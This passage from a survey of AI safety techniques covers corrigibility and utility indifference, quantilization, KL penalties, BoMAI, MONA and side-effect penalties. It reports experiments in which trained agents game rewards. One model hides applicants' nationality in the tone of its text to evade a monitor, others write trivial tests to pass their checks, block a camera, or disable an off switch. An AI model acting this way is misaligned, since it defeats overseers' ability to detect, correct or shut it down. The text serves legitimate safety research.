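$$\theta = \max_a \mathbb{E}[U_{\text{normal}} \mid a] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[U_{\text{suspend}} \mid a].$$

The idea goes back to *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010), which describes a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. The correction $\theta$ compensates the broom for whatever it would lose by stopping, so it has no reason to guard the button or to press it. But it also has no reason to keep the button working. Soares said that the broom would approve an update that deletes the button's code as dead code, or build helpers that ignore the button.

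Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, calculated the correction separately for each action the agent might take first. They proved that the agent then chooses its first action as if nobody will ever press the button. An agent writing software for heavy construction machinery won't accept even the slightest inconvenience to make the machines obey a shutdown command, however bad the consequences of being unable to stop them would be. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* compares this to a casino game. A gambler divides $100 between a red box and a blue box, and a coin toss decides which one he gets. The casino promises to top up the blue box to match the red, so he puts all his money in the red box. Similarly, an agent running a fleet of drones would give up nothing to make sure they land safely after a shutdown.

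The correction can give the agent a reason to press the button. Suppose a coin toss gives it 10 points for heads and nothing for tails. If it only watches, its expected score is 5. If it first builds an arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays off only when the coin lands heads, so the average score in the "off" case is 10. The correction sets the score in the "on" case to that same average. Building the arm therefore raises the agent's expected score from 5 to 10, so the agent builds it.

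Soares and colleagues wanted an agent that shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button, doesn't prevent the press, doesn't cause it, builds only helpers that also obey the button, and otherwise does its normal job. None of the score functions they examined met all five conditions.

A satisficing broom is easier to stop, at least when the chance that someone will stop it is small. Suppose stopping it early leaves the cauldron unfilled, and let $p$ be the chance that someone does so. The ordinary plan then has an expected score of $0.999(1-p)$, which stays above 0.95 as long as $p$ is below about 4.9%. If $p$ is higher, the ordinary plan falls short, and the broom has to look for a plan that reaches 0.95, such as one that includes disabling the button.

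### The strawberry on the plate

Nayebi (2026) presents corrigibility, the property of staying open to correction and shutdown, as an alternative to specifying all of human value. Supporters of limited tasks similarly hope that limits will be easier to specify than values, but this is disputed.

The dispute often involves Soares's example of a machine that must put a strawberry on a plate without causing catastrophic side effects. In Yudkowsky's harder version, the machine must put two strawberries that are identical down to their cells on the plate, and then do nothing else. Copying a strawberry cell by cell would take technology that nobody has, so only a very capable machine could do it.

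*Goal-concept identification* (Yudkowsky, 2016) treats conveying what a strawberry is as a separate problem. The designer has to convey the concept well enough that the machine doesn't deliver a plastic strawberry, but doesn't have to spell out every component of human value to do so. The instruction to "do nothing else" is much harder to define.

Some alignment researchers think that the instruction to do nothing else makes the strawberry task harder to specify than a person's values. The machine can't do nothing else, because it has to get atoms from somewhere and its work gives off heat. The designer must therefore mean no undesirable side effects, and specifying which effects are undesirable requires describing much of what people care about. A person's values, however, may be a natural concept with a fairly short mathematical definition. The designer would define what it means for any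 agent to have a goal, point the machine at a person, and let it work out the details. The definition could be short even if the values are complicated, just as "the contents of this library" is a short description of many books. A machine with good values might even fail the strawberry test, because passing would require it to stand by while people it could have helped died.

Defenders of limited tasks reply that people may not have a tidy set of values that a formula could pick out. The machine would have to work out from ordinary choices what people want in situations nobody has faced. It could not check the answer by asking them, because a powerful machine can mislead the people who judge it. Defenders also expect the first developers of such machines to have perhaps a year or two before someone else builds a dangerous one. They think that is far too little time to get human values right,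 but possibly enough for a narrow task. They also think a nearly correct attempt at human values could go wrong in much worse ways than a nearly correct strawberry machine that doesn't model people.

To avoid having to define "undesirable" side effects, some researchers would restrict what the machine thinks about, for example to a few cubic feet of space. Critics answered that a machine working very hard inside a small cube could still release a destructive amount of heat. Defenders of the idea agreed that this would be a danger with an extremely capable machine, and suggested using a weaker one, perhaps in Antarctica, and monitoring its waste.

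Both sides are comparing methods that nobody has made work. The objection is convincing for tasks in the open physical world, where nobody can list everything that might change, but less so where software can record the surroundings. A program can compare Emily's mailbox before and after the job to check that no message was moved, deleted or sent, and it needs no theory of her values to do so. But this comparison would not show whether the agent had copied a private message to a website.

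### Language models with a target to hold

Unlike the broom, a language model has already learned a good deal about judging outcomes. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that GPT-4 could tell people which outcomes were good or bad nearly as well as an average person. He did not expect near-future AI systems to fail dramatically at filling a cauldron. He accepted that getting a machine to care about human values is a separate problem, but thought MIRI had once expected specifying those values to be hard as well.

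His point also weakens the strawberry objection, because nobody has to define an undesirable side effect if a model can recognize one. But this might not be enough for a maximizer, because a search for the plan the model rates highest could easily turn up a plan the model has misjudged.

A model may also understand a bounded goal and still fail to keep to it. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, two small models now well behind the best. Each model had to keep a number near a target for 100 steps while random changes pushed the number up or down. At each step, the model replied with an amount to add. It earned one point per unit added, but if the number was more than 10 units from the target, the model lost 10 points for every unit of that distance.

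Both models largely succeeded when they had one number to manage. When they had two independent numbers, each with a target of 100, they sometimes did well for dozens of steps and then drove one number far too high. In one run, GPT-4o mini added 15, then 20, then 25, and by step 99 it was adding 325 at a time. The number finished 10,978 above its target. At step 99, the scoring rule gave the model 325 points for the addition and a penalty of about 110,000.

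The broom overfills because this raises its expected score, but the model was losing points heavily, so the cause must be different. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest, as one possible explanation, that the model was continuing the pattern of its own earlier answers. They illustrate the failures with selected runs and don't report how often the failures happened. The models could reply only with numbers, so they couldn't reason in writing, and newer models might do better. But the target was simple, and the feedback showed the overshoot at every step. A few lines of ordinary code could have ended the run once the number was 50 above its target.

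## Limiting how hard and how far ahead a system plans

A bounded goal does not limit how hard a system works at it, as the broom with its cameras and guards illustrates. Mild optimization means pursuing a goal well enough without searching for the most extreme solution. Capping the score does not produce mild optimization, because the system can still put unlimited effort into making the result more certain. A penalty for side effects has the same weakness, since a maximizer would put unlimited effort into shrinking the penalty.

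Arbital's *Limited AGI* describes the aim as "don't run the search" rather than making sure that the search returns the correct answer. This is hard in a system with general abilities because it has no separate modules for thinking about cars and about planes, so its designers can't make one weaker than the other. They have to limit something that affects all of its planning, such as the rule it uses to choose actions or how much of the future counts toward its reward.

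### Choosing among ordinary actions

A quantilizer has a different rule for choosing. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, presented the idea at a 2016 workshop, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes it. The procedure has three steps:

1. The designers choose a base distribution $\gamma$, which gives every action a probability. This could be how likely a person would be to take that action.
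2. The system ranks the actions by expected score.
3. It keeps the highest-ranked actions that together make up a fraction $q$ of the probability in $\gamma$, and draws one of them at random, in proportion to $\gamma$.

With $q = 1$, the system imitates the base distribution, and as $q$ approaches 0 it turns into a maximizer. Suppose the designers of an inbox agent have records of how 1,000 human assistants handled a request like Emily's. With $q = 0.01$, the agent ranks the 1,000 responses and picks one of the top ten at random. If one assistant emptied the mailbox, and a flaw in the score function ranked that response first, a maximizer would empty the mailbox every time, while the quantilizer would do so one time in ten.

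That is still 100 times as often as the human assistants did it, and 100 is the worst possible factor. Ignoring ties, the quantilizer takes action $a$ with probability

$$P(a) = \begin{cases} \gamma(a)/q & \text{if } a \text{ is in the best fraction } q \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

so no action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as before. Let $c(a) \geq 0$ be the harm that an action does. Then

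$$\mathbb{E}_P[c] = \sum_a P(a)\,c(a) \;\leq\; \sum_a \frac{\gamma(a)}{q}\,c(a) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_\gamma[c].$$

The expected harm is therefore at most $1/q$ times what it would be under the base distribution. The designers don't need to know $c$. Unlike the user of the Outcome Pump, they don't have to think of each disaster in advance, as long as ordinary actions do little harm on average.

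No other rule with the same guarantee gets a higher expected score than a quantilizer. To satisfy the bound for every possible harm, a rule has to satisfy it when all the harm comes from one action, so it cannot give any action $a$ a probability above $\gamma(a)/q$. A quantilizer scores highest within that limit because it gives the best actions the maximum probability and the rest none.

Suppose one ordinary action in a million leads to disaster. With $q = 0.01$, the chance of disaster is at most one in 10,000 per choice. Over 1,000 separate choices it is at most

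$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^{1000} \approx 0.095,$$

or about one in ten, compared with one in 1,000 for a person making the same number of ordinary choices. This is the worst case, in which every disastrous action ranks in the top 1%. If the score has nothing to do with which actions are disastrous, quantilizing adds no risk at all.

The rule also partly protects against a problem that worried Armstrong, in which a satisficer meets its target by turning itself into a maximizer. People hardly ever fill a cauldron by building an unlimited optimizer, so MIRI expected a quantilizer not to build one, even if that would raise its score.

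### Where the guarantee weakens

The strength of the guarantee depends on the base distribution. Taylor found that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have either very good or very bad results. Suppose ordinary investment decisions cause outsiders large losses about as often as large gains. These decisions do no harm on balance, but the bound is based only on the losses, so it allows expected losses up to 100 times as large, which is too weak a limit to be reassuring.

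The base distribution must also make good actions reasonably likely. If people steering a coffee-making robot by joystick succeed half the time, a quantilizer that draws from the best quarter of their actions will outperform them. If the base distribution is random motor commands instead, almost none of them will make coffee, so $q$ must be extremely small for the robot to succeed.

Repeated choices are a more serious problem than the one-in-ten figure suggests, because that calculation assumed that each disaster comes from a single choice. When a combination of choices causes the harm, the factors multiply. Three choices at $q = 0.01$ can make a particular combination $100^3$, or a million, times as likely as before. A disastrous combination that had a one-in-a-million chance of happening could therefore become certain without violating the bound.

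In an extreme example from Taylor, a trading program decides every minute whether to buy or sell one share, a choice it would ordinarily make by coin toss. Another computer records each decision as a 0 or a 1 and, after a million minutes, runs the file as a program. With $q = 0.5$, each decision is at most twice as likely as it would be with a coin toss. But together the decisions could spell out the code of a dangerous AI, which a million coin tosses would practically never do.

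A quantilizer could avoid this by ranking whole sequences of decisions, which keeps the factor at $1/q$ for the entire job. But it would then improve very little on ordinary behavior. Picking from the best hundredth provides as much selection as about 6.6 yes-or-no choices ($\log_2 100$), whether the job is one email or a year of correspondence.

Quantilization limits a very capable system the most. If only one in a billion plans that researchers might propose would cure a disease, $q$ has to be around a billionth for the system to find such a plan reliably. The bound on expected harm is then a billion times that of the base distribution, which is too loose to protect anyone. Whoever runs the system therefore always has a reason to lower $q$. The base distribution matters too, because a quantilizer that samples uniformly from all its possible actions isn't restrained by human habits. *Parametrically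 Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) includes quantilization among the decision rules it analyzes.

There is little practical experience with quantilizers. In a small test, whose code is listed on Ecosyste.ms, an agent ranked human demonstrations by a flawed score and imitated only the best ones. It earned more of the true reward than plain imitation or ordinary reinforcement learning in every simulated environment. But LessWrong's *Quantilization* calls the quantilizer more a theoretical tool than a design anyone could build. A reply in the newsletter of the research group Forethought says how to train one is still an open problem.

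### The penalty on drifting from a starting model

Developers already do something similar to language models. In reinforcement learning, a training program adjusts a model so that it earns more reward. To keep the model from changing too much, developers often subtract a penalty for its distance from the starting model $\pi_0$, which has learned mostly from human text. The trained model $\pi$ then maximizes

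$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta\, D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0), \qquad D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\!\left[\log \frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}\right],$$

where $r$ is the reward, $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty and $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are.

The starting model plays the role of $\gamma$, but the protection is weaker. A quantilizer limits the ratio $\pi(a)/\pi_0(a)$ for every action, while the KL penalty depends only on the average of its logarithm. A quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ has a divergence of $\log 100 \approx 4.6$, and its chance of causing the one-in-a-million disaster is at most 0.01%. A model that causes the disaster 38% of the time and otherwise behaves exactly like the starting model has about the same divergence. The penalty also sets no fixed limit on divergence, so a large enough reward can outweigh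 it. Another common practice, in which the developer draws $n$ answers from the starting model and keeps the one with the highest score, is closer to a quantilizer because no answer becomes more than $n$ times as likely as it was under the starting model.

Both approaches also depend on having the right distribution to stay near, and developers usually have only a model that imitates people they trust. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) examines how this weakens the KL penalty. An imitator trained on limited data gives some probability to actions the person would never take, because the data don't rule them out, and the penalty can then still allow those actions. The paper proposes a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability found among its plausible models of the person, so that the system avoids anything the person might never do. In unfamiliar situations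 this may exclude every action, so the system has to ask a person for help.

### Aiming for a target set

Aspiration-based agents do without a ranking from worse to better. Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, let the user name several quantities and a set of acceptable expected totals. For example, an instruction to buy ten oranges or apples for at most €1 each becomes

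$$\{(o, a, c) : o, a \geq 0;\; c \leq o + a = 10\},$$

where $o$ and $a$ are the numbers of oranges and apples and $c$ is the total cost in euros.

Before acting, the agent calculates which totals it can achieve. It then selects a few candidate actions and works out, for each, a smaller target set that it could still reach afterwards. It assigns the candidates probabilities that keep the overall average inside the original set, picks one at random with those probabilities, carries it out and updates the target. If it has bought four pieces of fruit for €3, it still needs six for at most €7. Dima and colleagues prove that the expected totals end up in the target set if they were achievable to begin with.

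Many actions usually satisfy the instruction, so the agent can choose among them using a second criterion, such as caution. Without one, it might steal the ten apples, which also satisfies the instruction and costs nothing. The user still has to think of anything the listed quantities leave out.

The method also requires a complete model of the environment, including the probability of every result of every action, and the agent must never return to an earlier state. The computing time grows in proportion to the number of possible transitions. This computation is manageable for a few fruit stalls, but nobody could write down a complete model for a mailbox connected to the internet.

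### An agent that cares about one episode

Designers can also limit how far ahead a system plans. Plans to gain money or influence usually take a long time to produce rewards, so a system whose rewards end early has less incentive to pursue them. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes an extreme version of this approach, a theoretical agent called BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence).

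BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. When the operator opens the door to leave, the episode ends. At step $j$ of episode $i$, which has $m$ steps, the agent maximizes only the reward left in that episode:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j'=j}^{m-1} r_{(i,j')}\right].$$

BoMAI cannot affect the outside world until the door opens, and by then it has received all of the episode's reward, so taking over the world would earn it no more reward, even if it had worked out exactly how. Many theorists expect almost any capable agent to seek power because power helps with almost any goal, and Cohen and colleagues present BoMAI as an exception.

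BoMAI learns partly from a human mentor, who takes over for whole episodes. The more BoMAI expects to learn from the mentor, the more likely it is to hand over control, and it does so less often over time. Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, and they expect it to earn far more. The proof assumes that the correct model of the world is among those BoMAI considers, so BoMAI would have to simulate the entire world alongside many alternatives, which no computer can do. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) extends the work and expresses the hope that designers of practical systems will adopt the same features.

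The argument depends on the sealed room as much as on the short horizon. Together they remove BoMAI's reason to seek power outside the room, but the operator is inside and gives out the rewards, so BoMAI still has a reason to flatter or mislead him. BoMAI is also indifferent to what happens when somebody carries out its research proposal after he leaves. Emily's agent could not work this way, since its job is to act on a mailbox outside the room.

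### Rewarding one step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) applied a short horizon to agents that work through many steps. *MONA* addresses reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through behavior its designers would not want. Such behavior is especially hard to detect when an early step sets up a later one. The researchers considered KL penalties inadequate because the distance from a starting model is not directly connected to how dangerous an action is or how hard it is to supervise. They also thought a quantilizer's $q$ and base distribution would be hard to choose well.

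MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. At step $i$ of a run that ends at step $T$, ordinary reinforcement learning favors the action that maximizes the expected sum of all the rewards still to come, while MONA counts only the current step:

$$\text{ordinary: } \max_a \mathbb{E}\left[r_i + r_{i+1} + \dots + r_T\right], \qquad \text{MONA: } \max_a \left(r_i^I + r_i^A\right).$$

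Here $r_i^I$ is the immediate reward and $r_i^A$ is an overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be later. The overseer must make this judgment without seeing the action's results. The agent can still learn long plans, but only through steps whose value the overseer can foresee. The agent is not necessarily limited to copying the overseer. If approval accurately reflects how well an expert would do after each action, a perfectly trained MONA agent earns at least as much expected reward as the expert.

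Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings, using the same rewards at each step for both. Rewards at the end also reinforced earlier steps in ordinary training, but not under MONA.

In the first setting, programming, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a problem and then code to pass them. It earned reward for tests that were valid and correct, whether or not they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests, many with the same answer, and then code that passed them without solving the problem. This model scored higher than the MONA model on the rewards used in training but lower on a separate set of good tests. The researchers ran each method ten times. They had prompted the model to act as a bad programmer so that it had room to improve, which makes the experiment somewhat artificial.

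In the loan experiment, the model rewrote an application to remove the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected the loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow did so 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. Ordinary training produced a model that almost never triggered the monitor, yet scored higher than was possible without knowing the nationality. It had learned to encode nationality in the tone of the rewritten applications. Its rewrite for a Welsh teacher with $61,468 in income and $61,113 in expenses described a "very low debt-to-income ratio", but its rewrite for an otherwise identical English applicant raised doubts. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, the ordinarily trained model's performance fell sharply, while the MONA model's did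 not change.

The third setting was a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earned a point for each box it pushed into the hole, and the run was supposed to end when the camera detected the first box going in. Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with a box and then pushed in both, while the MONA agent pushed in one. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to perform well, but even with large errors it did well without cheating at some horizons. A fourth setting, a series of auctions, was inconclusive because ordinary training did not lead to stable collusion either.

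These tests are simple, and two of them are only two steps long, but they support the central claim that MONA can prevent cheating without anyone having to detect it. A further loan experiment shows that this protection is easily lost. The researchers used a frozen copy of the model's decision on the rewritten application as the approval, instead of an overseer's judgment. The agent again learned to signal nationality through tone, because the frozen model responded to it.

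This matters for newer training methods that also score individual steps. *Learning from Environmental Feedback* (2026) describes the shift from scoring whole runs to scoring steps as crucial for long tasks. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) scores steps using information that becomes available after the run is over, which MONA rules out. An agent trained with hindsight scores gets feedback at every step but can still learn early actions that raise its reward later in ways nobody foresaw.

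MONA also makes a system somewhat less capable. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it. Because of this loss of ability, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, which they considered too weak, and the stakes too low, to need it. Their view of the stakes looks dated now that a routine task has led to a company losing its database and backups.

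MONA also does not stop an agent from cheating within a single step, such as by writing code that lists the expected test answers, or from trying to impress the overseer. Designers have to make each step small enough for someone to judge. Deleting an email takes only one step, so MONA would have helped Emily only if whoever approved such steps in training had recognized the deletion as a mistake.

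## Penalizing side effects

A penalty for side effects is meant to limit an agent without requiring its designer to foresee every mistake. The designer scores the agent on the task and subtracts points for changing the world more than the task requires. An agent asked to list emails that could be deleted then has a reason to leave them alone, even if nobody told it to.

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, split an agent's ideal reward into two parts. Designers can usually write the part that covers the task, because they built the agent for it. The other part covers everything the agent should leave as it is, which is far too much to write down. An impact measure, a formula that scores how much an action changes the world compared with a baseline, is a crude substitute for this second part. The substitute is reasonable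 where people have already arranged their rooms, offices and mailboxes roughly as they want them, because a large change there is more likely to be bad than good.

The idea has several origins. Arbital describes "low impact" as the open problem of getting an AI to do its task while changing as little as possible of the rest of the universe. Yudkowsky hoped that "large" would be easier to define than "harmful". The agent would avoid needless effects and report the large ones it expected, so that its user could check them. He accepted that it would sometimes hold back or ask unnecessarily. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) listed side effects among the practical problems of machine learning and warned that an agent might cause major disruption for "even a tiny advantage for the task at hand". *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) proposed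 comparing the world with one in which nobody ever switched the AI on.

Most later proposals have the form that Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give. At each step $t$ the agent receives

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \, d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1}),$$

where $r$ is the task reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, $s'_{t+1}$ is the baseline state, $d$ measures how far the actual state deviates from it, and $\beta$ sets the price of a deviation. A price is more flexible than a ban. An agent that may never do anything irreversible cannot make an omelette, because it cannot break the eggs. With a suitable $\beta$, the charge outweighs the few seconds an agent would save by walking through a vase, but not the reward for the omelette.

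### Counting what is no longer possible

The simplest choice for $d$ is the difficulty of getting back to the baseline state. Krakovna and colleagues point out a flaw in it. Once the agent has broken one vase, it can never get back, so the charge is already at its maximum and breaking 99 more costs nothing. Their alternative, relative reachability, averages over every state the world could be in:

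$$d_{RR}(x; b) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{y} \max\big(0,\, R(b; y) - R(x; y)\big), \qquad R(x;y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}\right].$$

Here $x$ is the current state, $b$ is the baseline state, $y$ runs through all $n$ possible states, and $R(x;y)$ is how easily the agent can get from $x$ to $y$. $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps this takes under a plan $\pi$, and the discount $\gamma_r$, at most 1, makes distant states count as harder to reach. If $\gamma_r = 1$, time doesn't matter and $R$ is the agent's best chance of ever reaching $y$. Because of the maximum with 0, the agent is penalized for states it has put out of reach but gets no credit for making new ones reachable.

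In a small invented example, an agent (A) has to reach a goal square (G), but a box (B) is in the way. The agent can push the box but not pull it.

```
.  A  .
.  B  .
.  G  .
.  .  .
```

Walking straight down takes two steps and leaves the box against the bottom wall, while going around takes four and leaves the box where it was. The box can be in any of 12 squares and the agent in any of the other 11, so the room has 132 possible arrangements. While the box is in either of the two middle squares, all 132 remain possible. Once it is against the bottom wall, the agent can't get behind it to push it back up, so the box can only slide along that wall, which leaves $3 \times 11 = 33$ arrangements. In a corner it can never move again, which leaves 11.

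With $\gamma_r = 1$, going around incurs no penalty. Pushing the box to the wall gives $d_{RR} = (132 - 33)/132 = 0.75$, and pushing it into a corner gives $(132-11)/132 \approx 0.92$. The simpler measure would give 1 for both.

If the agent loses one point per step, the shortcut saves two points, so the agent goes around when $0.75\beta > 2$, or $\beta > 2.7$. If the job were instead to put the box against the bottom wall for a reward of 50, the agent would still do it as long as $0.75\beta < 48$, or $\beta < 64$. Any $\beta$ between 2.7 and 64 gives the right behavior in both jobs.

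### Keeping other goals within reach

Attainable utility preservation, the proposal of Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaces states with goals. Their example is a factory robot that might spill paint. The spill would hamper every goal that needs a clean floor, probably including the goal that the designers had in mind but failed to write down. If the robot stays able to pursue many arbitrary goals, it will probably still be able to pursue the right one after the designers correct it. Its reward is

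$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda \, \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} |Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} Q_i(s,\varnothing)}.$$

$R(s,a)$ is the task reward, $N$ is the number of other goals, called auxiliary goals, and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing. $Q_i(s,a)$ is the most the agent could earn on goal $i$ if it took action $a$ now. The denominator turns the change into a fraction of what the agent could otherwise have earned, and $\lambda$ plays the same role as $\beta$.

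In the room with the box, for example, the agent might have four auxiliary goals, each worth 1 if still achievable: the box back at its starting square, the box against the top wall, the box in the bottom-left corner, and the agent in the top-left corner. Pushing the box to the bottom wall makes the first two goals impossible and leaves the other two possible, so the penalty is $\lambda \cdot 2/4 = 0.5\lambda$.

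Turner and colleagues penalize gains in ability as well as losses. If people will switch the agent off unless it acts, disabling the switch would improve its prospects on nearly every goal, and a penalty for losses alone would not apply. However, Krakovna and colleagues note that penalizing gains also discourages an agent from making improvements that people would welcome.

### Compared with what?

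The baseline matters as much as the measure, because each of the usual choices gives the agent a different bad incentive.

If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to stop people from changing anything. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this with a restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a plate of sushi to a hungry customer. The agent takes the plate off the belt to avoid a penalty, because nobody can restore the starting state once the customer eats the sushi.

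If the penalty compares the world with what would have happened had the agent done nothing from the start, the agent has no reason to stop a customer from eating sushi off a conveyor belt, since the customer would have eaten it anyway. But this baseline causes a different problem when the agent is rewarded for rescuing a vase that is about to fall off the end of the belt. The vase breaks in the baseline, so an intact vase counts as a deviation at every step after the rescue. The agent therefore collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt to break, undoing the benefit of its task.

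A third baseline, stepwise inaction, compares each action with doing nothing at that step only. An agent that rescues a vase from a conveyor belt is penalized for this only once, so it has no reason to put the vase back. But this baseline misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact a moment later, and by the time it breaks, it would break even if the agent did nothing, so the breakage is part of the baseline. The remedy is to simulate what follows the action and what follows doing nothing, with the agent idle from then on in both cases, and compare the results.

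This remedy has its own problems. Lindner and colleagues discuss an agent that opens the front door to go shopping, in a house where the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. Under the simulation, the agent is penalized for the broken vase as soon as it opens the door and gets no credit for closing the door behind it, even though people would want it to undo this effect. Doing nothing may also be a terrible standard of comparison. If an agent driving on a winding road does nothing, the car crashes, so compared with that outcome the agent would not be penalized for spilling coffee on the seats. The comparison works better for an agent managing an inbox, which is usually fine if left alone for an hour.

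### Experiments in simulated worlds

Krakovna and colleagues tested combinations of baseline and measure on small grids like the one above, training agents by trial and error for 10,000 episodes. They scored the best behavior 1 and the unwanted behavior 0. In two of the tests, a badly chosen penalty did worse than none. In the sushi restaurant, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8, while relative reachability with the starting-state baseline scored 0. In the vase test, an agent with no penalty scored 0.98, while relative reachability with a discount and the inaction baseline scored 0. On a third grid, where the short route pushed a box into a corner, the agent without a penalty scored 0 and relative reachability came close to 1. With the stepwise baseline, both relative reachability and attainable utility did well on all three grids. However, the researchers chose each $\beta$ using a hidden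 score that measured the behavior they wanted, and a designer with such a score would hardly need the penalty.

Turner and colleagues tested attainable utility preservation on five grids, which featured, in turn, a crate, a pacing human, an off switch, a vase to rescue from a conveyor belt, and a pallet moving towards a person. Using random auxiliary goals, the method got the best outcome on all five, while an ordinary agent failed three. Changing either of two design choices brought back a failure. With the inaction baseline, the agent put the rescued vase back on the belt, and with a penalty only for losses in attainable utility, it disabled the off switch. The successful agent planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of its world. A version without such a model also disabled the switch.

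SafeLife, which Wainwright and Eckersley (2019), in *SafeLife 1.0*, introduced, is a harder test. It is a grid game built on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on how many living neighbors they have, so a small disturbance can spread. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, rewarded agents for building gray patterns or removing red cells, and separately measured how much they disturbed green patterns that the reward ignored. SafeLife has billions of states, too many for the earlier method. The researchers instead trained a small network on 100,000 randomly collected views of the game to compress each view into a single number, and used that number as the only auxiliary goal. They then compared agents with and without the penalty:

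| Task | Side effects, as a share of those without the penalty | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, fewer green cells | 28% | higher |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | about equal |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |

Surprisingly, one meaningless goal helped, and the agent sometimes received more reward on its task as well. Turner and colleagues suspected that destroying a pattern makes most goals harder to achieve, so a penalty based on almost any goal would reflect the damage. They could not explain why four or eight auxiliary goals worked less well than one. A cruder method, which penalized every cell that differed from its initial value, prevented more damage on two of the tasks, but the agent usually received no reward where new cells appeared at random. The results in the table come from the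 same levels the agents trained on. The agent stopped moving when the researchers raised $\lambda$ far enough.

Turner has since added a note to his blog post *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, calling it a misconception that reward functions specify an agent's goals. In his later view, reward shapes what the system learns during training. A penalty in the reward function may therefore produce careful behavior on the training levels without giving the agent a general aversion to side effects.

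### Language-model agents

Very little published work applies impact measures to agents built on language models. One obstacle is that nobody can calculate $Q_i$, the best achievable result for each auxiliary goal, after every possible email or command. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers have mostly looked for side effects in these agents during evaluation, not training.

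Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, come closest to a direct application. They keep the arithmetic of attainable utility preservation but replace the $Q_i$ with scores from other models. If $q_i(s,a)$ is overseer $i$'s score for an action and $a_0$ is a cautious default, the agent picks the action that maximizes

$$U(s,a) - \lambda_t \sum_i |q_i(s,a) - q_i(s,a_0)|,$$

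where $U$ is its own estimate of the action's usefulness. The method also sets $\lambda$ automatically. After each step it adds $\eta(\ell_t - \alpha)$, where $\ell_t$ is the harm observed, $\alpha$ is the rate of harm the user will tolerate and $\eta$ is a step size. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\eta = 0.1$, a full violation raises $\lambda$ by 0.09 and a clean step lowers it by 0.01, so nine clean steps cancel one violation. This pushes the long-run rate towards one in ten.

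Overman and Bayati tested the method on text adventure games that offer ethically doubtful choices. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored its options, each for one concern such as honesty or preventing harm. In one game, the player without a penalty committed avoidable violations at a rate of 21.5% and earned a reward of 54.0. With a target of 10%, the rate was 10.9% and the reward was 49.0. With a target of 15%, the rate was 12.7% and the reward was 55.5, slightly higher than without a penalty.

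However, the overseers were judging ethics, not the size of a change. The experiment supports penalties that a model can adjust as it goes, but it does not meet Yudkowsky's goal of defining "large" without defining "harmful". The method also requires checking after each action whether a violation occurred, and Overman and Bayati consider it poorly suited to very rare catastrophes because it controls an average.

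*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) ranks a version of attainable utility preservation fourth among an agent's five goals, after deference to people, a working off switch and truthfulness, and before the task. Because the agent cannot see the whole state of the world, the penalty compares how well it expects to be able to achieve each auxiliary goal before and after an action. Nayebi chooses the weights so that the task reward cannot outweigh the penalty, as a large enough reward can in Turner's formula. He proves his results for an idealized game between a person and an assistant with an off switch.

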